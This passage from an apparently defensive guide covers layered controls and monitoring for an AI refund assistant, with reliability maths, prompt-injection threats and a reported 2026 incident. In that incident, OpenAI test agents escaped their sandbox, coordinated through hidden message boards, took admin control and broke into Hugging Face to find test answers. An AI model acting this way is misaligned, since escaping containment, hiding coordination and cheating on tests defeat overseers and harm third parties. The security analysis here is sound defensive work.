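The layers in this example have no influence on each other, and within each group their misses are independent. The correlation comes entirely from the attacks. An attack that has got past one layer is probably a hard one, so the other layer misses it 68% of the time instead of 10%. Adding more layers of the same kind helps surprisingly little:

| Number of layers | Missed by all, if misses are independent | Missed by all, with easy and hard attacks |
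|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.7% |

For any two layers A and B that work separately on each attack, the general formula is:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

θ_A(x) is the probability that layer A misses attack x, and Q_A is the average of that probability over all attacks, weighted by how often each occurs. The covariance, cov, measures whether the same attacks are hard for both layers. It is positive if they are, zero if there is no relation, and negative if the attacks that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. In the example the product is 0.01 and the covariance is 0.0576, so multiplying the average miss probabilities leaves out most of the risk.

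The formula comes from research on software faults. In N-version programming, several teams write a program for the same job, and a voting mechanism compares the outputs, so that a mistake by one team does no harm. Eckhardt and Lee asked in 1985 what would happen if the teams worked in complete isolation. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain their answer. If all the teams work by the same process, an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. The two θ functions are then the same, and the covariance becomes a variance:

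P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average difficulty of the inputs, and Var(θ) is how much the difficulty varies. Because a variance can't be negative, even programs written in isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard. In a constructed example with five possible inputs, Littlewood and colleagues find that one program fails 0.58% of the time and a pair fails together 0.37% of the time. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together only 0.0034% of the time, about 110 times less often.

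Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. A problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so the covariance can be negative and a pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This has to be measured for any real pair, and Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in advance.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

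John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

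Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But several programs often failed on the same case, far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On some cases, eight failed at once. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

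Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. Later experiments also found that programs failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, so the finding doesn't depend on this one experiment.

The extra programs were still useful. Littlewood and colleagues point out that Knight and Leveson also calculated how groups of three programs would have done if the majority decided. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were worse than some single programs, so the average is no guarantee for any particular system. Similarly, a second layer of controls will usually help the shop, but the shop can't work out how much from the two layers' separate miss rates.

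Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming that parts fail independently at extreme levels of reliability. Designers are tempted to assume independence because testing the whole system takes so much work. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and about 4.6 million for no more than once in a million. If two parts each fail once in 1,000 uses, multiplying their rates gives one in a million, so a few thousand tests of each part would appear to give the same assurance.

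The question is topical again because language models have made programs easy to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many versions from one specification. If a single model writes them all, they come from one process, which is the unfavourable case Eckhardt and Lee described.

### Layers with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same mathematics to attacks. They argue that probability applies even though attackers act on purpose, because it describes the uncertainty of the defender, who doesn't know what the attacker will do even if the attacker does.

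Their main example is a company choosing two intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of a break-in. The obvious choice is the two with the lowest miss rates. This can be wrong, because the result also depends on the covariance. The shop can see why by looking for a partner for the layer in the earlier example, which misses 2% of easy attacks and 82% of hard ones:

| Second layer | Misses of easy attacks | Misses of hard attacks | Misses overall | Missed by both layers | Missed by both if half of all attacks are hard |
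|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses | 2% | 82% | 10% | 6.8% | 34% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 11% | 1% | 10% | 0.28% | 0.52% |
| Worse overall, but better on hard attacks | 20% | 10% | 19% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

The layer in the bottom row misses almost twice as many attacks as the one in the top row, but it works much better in combination with another layer. A buyer who saw only the overall miss rates would reject it.

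Littlewood and Strigini call the deliberate version of this "tailored diversity". The designer makes each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. They therefore want miss rates for each type of attack, whereas most published tests of their time gave only an average. Separate rates also allow a cautious estimate of the combined miss rate without assuming that the layers fail independently. Within each type, two layers together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. For the pair with opposite weaknesses, the combined miss rate is therefore at most 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 1%, or 1.9%.

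The right-hand column of the table matters because attackers choose which attacks to send. Once they discover that the hard ones work, they will send more of them, and the pair with the same weaknesses will go from missing one attack in 15 to missing one in three. In general, attackers who adapt to a known defence do much better than tests with a fixed set of attacks suggest.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

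Many AI systems use one language model to check another. If the two have the same weaknesses, the check adds little. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They took pairs of models and counted how often, on questions both got wrong, the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

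| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a ranking run by Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Ranking run by Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Buying the second model from another company would not have helped much. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and about 7 on the Hugging Face ranking. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where more accurate models shared more of their errors even when different companies built them. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published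 connection between the two.

Each company's best model was also tested as a judge of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. They often overrated models from their own company by even more.

These figures measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. The covariance formula requires the share of all cases in which both are wrong, so the figures can't be used in it directly. A filter that can only allow or block has just one way to miss an attack, so two filters that both miss it have always made the same mistake.

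Two other studies come closer to what the formula needs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and every model was wrong on 1.6% of them. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong together on only 0.003% of questions, even if each model had been wrong half the time. When models failed on the same question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models may have contributed to that shortfall, but the vote could not correct errors that the models shared.

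In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed on the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model had independently been wrong three times in four, the expected number of questions that all of them failed would be less than one. Some of the agreement came from errors in the test's answer key, which caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The shop could be misled in the same way if it tested two controls against a list of valid refunds that contained mistakes.

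All of this evidence comes from exams. Recognising a hostile email is a different task, and models may share more or fewer errors on it. Until someone measures the shared errors for a particular pair of models, it is more cautious to assume that the second will miss many of the attacks that deceived the first. The shop's policy check complements the assistant better than a second model would, because it uses facts that the attacker's email can't change.

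### Common causes

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. In a common-cause failure, one weakness or event defeats several layers at once, as when the break-up of the bomber over Goldsboro disabled two of its safety mechanisms. If such an event happens with probability *c*, and two layers otherwise miss attacks independently at rates m₁ and m₂, then:

P(both miss) = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂

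With c = 1% and two layers that each miss 10%, the combined miss rate is about 2%, twice what multiplication alone would give. A third layer with the same dependence lowers it to 1.1%, but more layers like it cannot bring it below 1%. At that point the shop would do better to remove the common cause.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers that help computers find internet addresses. The servers are in different places, so a flood or fire will rarely affect them all. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each must do 13 times the work. But if he finds a defect that opens a back door in the software of every server, he can break into the other 12 with almost no extra work, however far apart they are.

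AI systems have several dependencies of this kind:

| What the layers share | How they fail together | How the shop could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One base model behind the assistant and the filter | Wording that misleads the assistant also gets past the filter | Check payments with fixed rules |
| One credential store | A thief who gets into it can make payments, change the policy rules and delete the log | Keep the keys for payments, rules and logs in separate stores, with different administrators |
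| One vendor for several controls | A faulty update or a break-in at the vendor disables them all | Buy or build at least one control elsewhere |
| One misconfigured network | The assistant can reach the payment service directly, so its requests bypass both the policy engine and the log | Have the payment service refuse requests from anywhere but the engine |
| One order database | An import error puts one Martin's order under the other's name, so the policy check approves the refund and the reconciliation finds nothing wrong | Compare a sample of orders with the original payment records |

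The last row applies to Threat D in the shop's coverage table, the refund to the wrong customer. This threat has a depth of two, and both layers work well when the assistant confuses the Martins, but both fail when the database has their records mixed up. The shop can find such cases by listing the data, model, password, supplier and person each control depends on, then checking each row of the table for dependencies that controls share.

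Darapaneni and colleagues add that layers can fail together because of language. If neither the input filter nor the output filter can read Telugu written in Latin letters, an attack in that form passes both, however low their miss rates in English.

### Testing layers together

The shop should combine controls that work in different ways and use different information, and then test them together. It can't calculate how often both layers miss the same attack from their separate miss rates, so it has to send the same attacks to both and record which ones each layer misses.

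Suppose the shop sends 200 attacks and each layer misses 20. If the misses were independent, the shop would expect two attacks to get past both layers. If 14 do, the second layer is catching only six of the 20 that the first let through, and the shop should look at what the 14 have in common. They might all be in German, or all ask for less than £200.

In normal operation, an attack that the policy check blocks never reaches the reconciliation. The shop therefore has to run this test on a copy of the system, with test accounts, in which the policy check records its decision but lets every request through. It should also list the results by type of attack and, as with single controls, repeat the test after each update.

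Littlewood and Miller showed that when one alarm is enough to stop a payment, it is best, other things being equal, to spread the layers evenly over the available methods of building them. With five layers and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that this result doesn't carry over to majority votes. In a two-out-of-three vote, three programs built by different methods can do worse than three built by the same method, because the different methods' weaknesses may overlap in pairs.

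### What another layer costs

Qi and colleagues note that added safeguards can make an agent less useful or more expensive to run, even as they prevent catastrophic failures. The most visible drawback is false refusals. In illustrative figures from Darapaneni and colleagues, the input and output filters together block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

The differences that help two layers catch more attacks can also lead them to refuse more honest customers. If two filters each refuse 3% of honest customers, the total stays at 3% when they always refuse the same ones but rises to 5.9% when they refuse customers independently. One way to limit this is to make the second layer a monitoring control, so that a false alarm takes up the accountant's time but doesn't delay the customer's refund.

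Delay also adds up when checks run one after another. A chain of three judge models like those Ge tested would take about three seconds per call.

Complexity is harder to quantify. Knight and Leveson observe that redundancy can lower a system's reliability, because there are more components to fail. Keeping teams independent also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was itself a defence against mistakes in the requirements.

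In security, a new component may also give the attacker another way in. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that adding redundancy to protect nuclear sites can backfire. The shop would run a similar risk if it bought a monitoring product that needed administrator access to the policy engine. Anyone who broke into the product could then switch off the engine, defeating both layers with one break-in.

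Before adding a layer, the shop can weigh its benefit against its false refusals. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a day, ten of them attacks, and already has two layers with the same weaknesses on hard attacks. A third layer of the same kind, which independently refuses 3% of honest customers, would stop one more attack about every eight days and turn away about 28 more honest customers every day, or more than 200 for each extra attack stopped. A third layer with the opposite weaknesses and the same rate of false refusals would turn away about 40 honest customers for each extra attack stopped.

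## Why designs without monitoring fail

However many preventive layers the shop pays for, some bad refunds will get past all of them, and what happens next depends on whether anyone notices. The argument against designs without monitoring runs as follows:

1. Every preventive control lets some harmful actions through.
2. Attempts repeat. An attacker who fails can try again, and a system that makes mistakes will make more of them as it handles more cases.
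3. If nobody notices a failure, nobody stops it or repairs the weakness behind it.
4. Harm therefore accumulates for as long as the system runs.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, because filters, judge models and trained refusals all miss some attacks, and even a perfect policy check would allow the small refunds in threat E. The third premise has two exceptions. A cap on losses, such as keeping no more than £1,000 in the account that pays refunds, works whether or not anyone is watching. And a customer, a bank or a journalist may notice what the operator misses, though the operator is then relying on other people's monitoring.

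The conclusion is about expected harm over time. A shop could run an unmonitored assistant for a year and lose nothing, or lose a good deal without noticing.

### What it is worth to notice a failed attempt

Suppose that each hostile email has a 1% chance of success. As with the trained refusals at the start, 100 independent attempts then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose the shop notices each failed attempt with a probability of only 20%, and shuts the attacker out when it does. Every attempt has three possible results:

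- it succeeds (1%);
- it fails and the shop notices (0.99 × 0.2, or 19.8%);
- it fails and the shop doesn't notice (79.2%), so the attacker tries again.

Only the first two results end the series. With *p* as the chance of success per attempt and *d* as the chance that the shop notices a failure, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.198) ≈ 4.8%

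This holds even if the attacker has unlimited time.

| Share of failed attempts that the shop notices | Attacker succeeds within 100 attempts | Attacker succeeds with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 44% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 17% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

A detector that misses four in five failed attempts is still useful because it gets a new chance with each attempt. To achieve the same 4.8% chance of a success over 100 attempts by prevention alone, the shop would have to cut the success rate per attempt from 1% to about 0.05%, a twentyfold reduction. Even then, the chance of a success would rise to 39% over 1,000 attempts.

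The calculation depends on the attacker staying out. If he can return under new names, each one gives him another 4.8% chance of success, and after 20 names his overall chance is back to 63%. Blocking an email address therefore does little if he can get a new one for free. The shop gains more by using the failed attempts to find and repair the weakness, because a repair works against every name.

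Failed attempts must also leave signs that someone can notice. Threat E leaves none, because all the fraudster's claims succeed. Threat D has no attacker to shut out, but a shop that learns of one mix-up between customers can correct the cause before it leads to another.

### How layers hide the loss of a layer

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, pointed out that layered systems hide the loss of a layer. If a shop has two controls and one fails, the other usually catches the problem, so the staff see no change and still believe that both work. If the shop had only one control, somebody would eventually ask why money was missing.

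Suppose a software update breaks the part of the policy check that compares bank accounts. The next email with hidden instructions asks for a £400 refund, which goes to the employee who approves refunds above £200. She refuses it. The shop has lost nothing, so nobody investigates and the check stays broken. The next attacker asks for £190, which doesn't need her approval, and the shop pays it.

Silent failures build up if nobody looks for them. Suppose that two layers each have a 5% chance per month of quietly ceasing to work, independently of each other. After a year without checks, the chance that both are down is (1 − 0.95¹²)², or about 21%. If somebody tests both every month and repairs whatever has stopped, the chance that both fail in the same month is 0.25%. (The 5% is invented.)

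The shop can detect such a loss by recording which layer stopped each bad request. When an employee or the daily reconciliation catches something the policy check should have refused, that is a warning that the policy check may be failing, even though the shop has lost no money. A check that used to refuse five requests a week and now refuses none may also have stopped working.

After its own agents carried out an attack in July 2026, OpenAI similarly concluded that security gaps often appear through human error, or through several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. It therefore recommends running AI agents that continually try to break a system's most important security rules, to find out whether the rules still hold.

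### The two tables without monitoring

Deleting the monitoring column from the shop's coverage table has this effect:

| Threat | Controls that remain | Depth before | Depth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Instructions hidden in an email | Policy check | 2 | 1 |
| B. Forged policy in the knowledge base | Source labels, policy check | 3 | 2 |
| C. Refund tool that changes after approval | Signed, fixed versions | 2 | 1 |
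| D. Refund to the wrong customer | Policy check | 2 | 1 |
| E. Stream of small refunds | None | 1 | 0 |

Deleting the monitoring column reduces coverage from 100% to 80%. In practice, coverage falls to 60%, because signed versions do nothing against threat C while the payment company runs the tool on its own server. Deleting the provenance or mediation column instead would leave at least one control against every threat.

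In the heatmap example, which uses invented losses, the yearly loss from threat E rises from £6,300 to £9,000 without monitoring, and the loss from threat C rises from £1,500 to £5,000. Even if losses from the other three threats don't increase, the total rises from £9,040 to £15,240.

This result depends partly on the choice of threats. E is a fraud that can only be seen across many refunds, so detecting it depends on monitoring. Without monitoring, an organisation whose threats can each be seen in a single action would lose depth but not coverage.

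Chu's grid of 28 cells, whose rows are unrelated to refunds, provides a second test. Three of the 15 kinds of defence could count as monitoring because they watch for signs of trouble instead of restricting what an agent can do: behavioural monitoring, which tracks an agent's decisions over many sessions; collusion detection, which looks for agents that secretly coordinate; and interpretability tools.

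| Defences removed from the grid | Empty cells out of 28 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Behavioural monitoring | 7 |
| Behavioural monitoring and collusion detection | 8 |
| Those two and interpretability tools | 13 |
| Those three and human review | 17 |

Removing all three empties the whole row for the agent's reasoning and leaves only one filled cell in the column for harms that come at no fixed time. Human review is part of mediation in the refund assistant's scheme, so the corresponding figure for the shop's table is 13.

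Most of the increase comes from interpretability tools. Removing behavioural monitoring alone changes nothing because, in the grid, those tools cover the same cells. If interpretability tools count only for immediate harm, which Chu considers closer to the truth, removing behavioural monitoring alone raises the number of empty cells from eight to 11. All three newly empty cells concern harm that comes in a later session or at no fixed time.

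Seven of the 15 defences mediate what an agent does by checking or restricting it: filtering, injection detection, sandboxing, three controls on memory, and human review. Removing them leaves 14 cells empty, about as many as removing the monitoring defences, so the recount doesn't make monitoring more important than mediation. Removing mediation empties the rows for memory and tools, whereas removing monitoring mainly empties cells for the agent's reasoning and for slow harms.

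### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack offers a detailed record of how long a failure lasts when people do or don't notice it, which a table can't show. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had left some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers.

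OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates for what the agents did and for when somebody noticed:

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left notes for one another in a shared software service | 12 May | An internal team, around 26 May | Leaders of incident response still did not know of the message board in early July |
| Took administrator control of that service | 26 June | Incident responders, 5 July | OpenAI took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials |
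| Scanned OpenAI's research network for openings | By 27 June | A security monitoring tool, 27 June | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| Overloaded the service until it crashed | Late on 4 July | A monitoring alert, 5 July | Responders investigated and found the administrator takeover |
| Broke into Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July |
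| Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | A security monitoring tool, 19 July | OpenAI began to stop the tests |

OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. It told the public soon after making the connection, in a first notice dated 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

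By contrast, staff noticed the message board within about two weeks. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it was not until 5 August that OpenAI first disclosed how the agents had used such a board in the attack. That was ten weeks after the internal team's observation. Late detection lets the harm continue, and late disclosure leaves other organisations unprepared for the same problem. Because a company can be prompt with one and slow with the other, the announcement date alone reveals little about its monitoring.

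### Alerts without a response

OpenAI did have monitoring, and some of it worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the internal team's observation came more than six weeks before it.

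These warnings failed at different points between record and response. On 27 June, the tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced it to agents that were using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. But the on-call staff misjudged the situation and let the test continue. The alert may have seemed to have an innocent explanation because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce suspicious activity. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

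Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the message board in May and the responders had seen it in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it when they repaired the service on 5 and 6 July. They blocked the flaw the agents had used and removed a shared password, but left a weakness that OpenAI had not understood. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built a new message board out of folder names and reached the internet by another route.

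After the attack, OpenAI found other evidence when it reviewed the written reasoning of its models from past training runs. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computers had become more frequent during the training that contributed to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had kept the records that made this review possible, but nobody had checked them for this behaviour earlier, so the review came too late to prevent anything.

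The alert that finally started OpenAI's response came from a monitoring tool that detected unusual requests on OpenAI's own systems. This activity was outside the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, so monitoring there could not catch the attack itself. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its part in the attack. The two companies made the connection by comparing findings. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already found one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation.

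The case also supports the premise that attempts repeat. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks, which make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to use the board. An agent with a large computing budget keeps trying other methods, some of them forbidden, after a person would have given up on an impossible task.

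OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have helped. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product cut the models' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs tested. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. Small risks also add up over many runs. If the chance of a break-in per run fell from 10% to 0.1%, a company that made 1,000 runs would still have a 63% chance of at least one break-in.

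Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July, so independent evidence is limited to those dates. That week includes the attack but not the warnings of May and June or the detection on 19 July. For those, the public has only OpenAI's account. The security company CrowdStrike and other hired advisers helped to validate its key findings. Much of the account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it more credible, but OpenAI still chose which failures to describe.

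The OpenAI case shows that having detection tools is not enough. If an alert doesn't lead to a correct decision, the failure continues as if nobody had noticed. The case can't show what happens to a design without monitoring, since OpenAI had it.

### What incident records show about monitoring

A single case may be unusual, so Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for broader evidence on whether organisations that monitor their systems do better. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They left out scams and other malicious misuse, so the sample is closer to threat D, the assistant's own mistake, than to threat A.

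Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the rest to light. Mumtaz and colleagues then used software to search the reports for signs that the organisation had met the requirements of several governance frameworks:

| Measure | Detected internally (24 incidents) | Detected by outsiders (456 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
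| At least partly met the EU AI Act's rule on monitoring after sale | 87.5% | 5.3% |
| High or moderate alignment with NIST's risk management framework | 95.8% | 58.1% |

The first row is weaker evidence for monitoring than it looks, because the comparison is partly circular. To decide whether an organisation had met the monitoring rule, the software used how the incident was detected, along with words in the report that suggested monitoring. Detection by internal monitoring therefore counted as evidence of compliance.

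NIST's framework includes monitoring, but it also covers responding to incidents, telling people about them and withdrawing systems, so the second row is less circular. The gap is also much smaller. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that 24 incidents are few and that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways. A company with a good security team probably has better detection and better procedures, without one causing the other.

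The word "compliance" can also mislead. An organisation failed the measure if the published reports showed no sign of monitoring. It had not broken the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The study also didn't measure whether internally detected incidents did less damage or ended sooner, which matters most to the shop.

The 5% may understate how often organisations detect their own failures, because the database collects incidents that became public, and a company that finds and fixes its own mistake has little reason to announce it. Suppose that companies detect half of 1,000 failures themselves and that 5% of those become public, while every failure that outsiders detect does. The public record would then contain 25 incidents detected by companies and 500 detected by outsiders, so internal monitoring would appear to have detected only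 about 5%. In the AI cloud services mentioned earlier, people reported 38.3% of incidents, and automated monitors evidently caught most of the others.

In 57.5% of the incidents, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, but mostly in response to harm. Only 9.4% showed signs of continuous monitoring. So the organisations were often able to stop their systems, but many seem to have lacked a way to find out early that they should. The public reports can't rule out that some of them knew and did nothing.

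Chu's figure that fewer than 20% of enterprise deployments monitor behaviour across sessions should be dropped, because the cited source does not support it. Chu attributes the figure to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used agent products from public information and correspondence with developers. The Index did not survey enterprise deployments, and its findings include no such percentage.

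Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 agent products gave users no monitoring of their usage, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. Ten provided detailed records of the agent's actions. Four had no documented way to stop the agent, even though it could run by itself, and some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not a single one. A product may have features that its maker doesn't document, so these numbers reflect what a buyer can find out before signing a contract. The shop should ask for the missing information, since it can't build its monitoring on records that the supplier doesn't provide.

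### When the harm comes before the alert

The most serious objection to relying on monitoring is that some acts can't be undone. By the time an alert goes off, the money is in a foreign account or the customer's data is on a public website. Even a shop that noticed every failed attempt would face a 1% chance that the first attempt succeeded. Monitoring can't lower that risk, so if a single success would be intolerable, the shop has to prevent it.

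The problem is worse when agents act quickly. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of computers in under 13 hours. A daily reconciliation or a person who read alerts only during office hours would have been too slow.

But few serious harms happen without earlier warning signs. In threat A, the attacker's first four emails may fail before the fifth works, and each failure is a chance to catch him before he has taken anything. OpenAI had six weeks of such signs. For irreversible actions, the shop therefore gets the most from monitoring if it watches for what usually comes before them, such as refused requests, changes to the policy document and unexpected new tools. It can also hold large refunds for an hour so that an alert in that time can still stop them, though this means a small delay for honest customers.

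### Alerts nobody reads, and logs that tell too much

Another objection is that monitoring looks good in a coverage table but does little in practice. Most alerts are false, as in the example of the million tool calls, and people stop reading them. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balancing sensitivity against the burden of alerts will get harder as systems grow. Alerts that nobody reads may even be worse than no alerts, if the director relies on them and decides that the shop can manage with weaker prevention.

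This is a good reason to be strict about what counts as monitoring. The shop should fill the cell for E only if the weekly alert goes to a named person who has the time to read it and the authority to suspend refunds. By that standard, the alert of 27 June would not have counted as a working defence, because nobody stopped the test. A few alerts that always lead to a decision are more useful than hundreds that are only filed.

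Logs also endanger the people they describe. The shop's records contain names, addresses, bank details and complaints that may mention an illness or a divorce. Anyone who steals the log gets all of this, and an employee can misuse it too. Sidhu and colleagues note that replacing names with pseudonyms doesn't fully protect people, given research on attacks that identify them in such data.

How much monitoring intrudes on customers' privacy depends on the threat. To catch threat A, the accountant needs to know only whether each payment went back to the account that paid for the order, and the shop can delete the comparison soon afterwards. Catching threat E is much more intrusive because it requires weeks of history and a search for links between customers. The shop can reduce the intrusion by having its software use a secret key to turn each address into a code. The same address always gives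 the same code, so the accountant can see that thirty claims share an address without learning where anybody lives. Only someone investigating a suspected fraud then needs the original records. Whoever holds the key could still work out the addresses by trying likely ones, so the shop should not give the key to anyone who reads the log.

### Narrow systems and strict rules

The last objection, that a system with few abilities and strict rules may not need monitoring, is right for some systems. An assistant that can only tell a customer when her parcel will arrive has little power to cause harm, and if ordinary software restricts it to her orders, the shop might reasonably spend its money elsewhere. The customer will also soon notice a wrong answer, when the parcel doesn't arrive.

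The refund assistant is narrow too. Suppose its tool can return money only to the account that paid, only once per order, and never more than the purchase price. Threat A's payment to a stranger is then impossible, as long as every payment goes through the tool and the tool works as described. Threat C breaks the second condition, because the payment company can change the tool without telling the shop, and Threat E succeeds even when both conditions hold.

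A cap on total refunds would contain E without detecting it, but the shop has to set the cap above what it normally pays. If it normally refunds £1,500 a week and sets the cap at £2,000, a patient fraudster can take up to £500 a week, or £26,000 a year, without exceeding it. The cap limits how fast the shop loses money, but even when every rule works as intended, the loss continues until somebody notices it.
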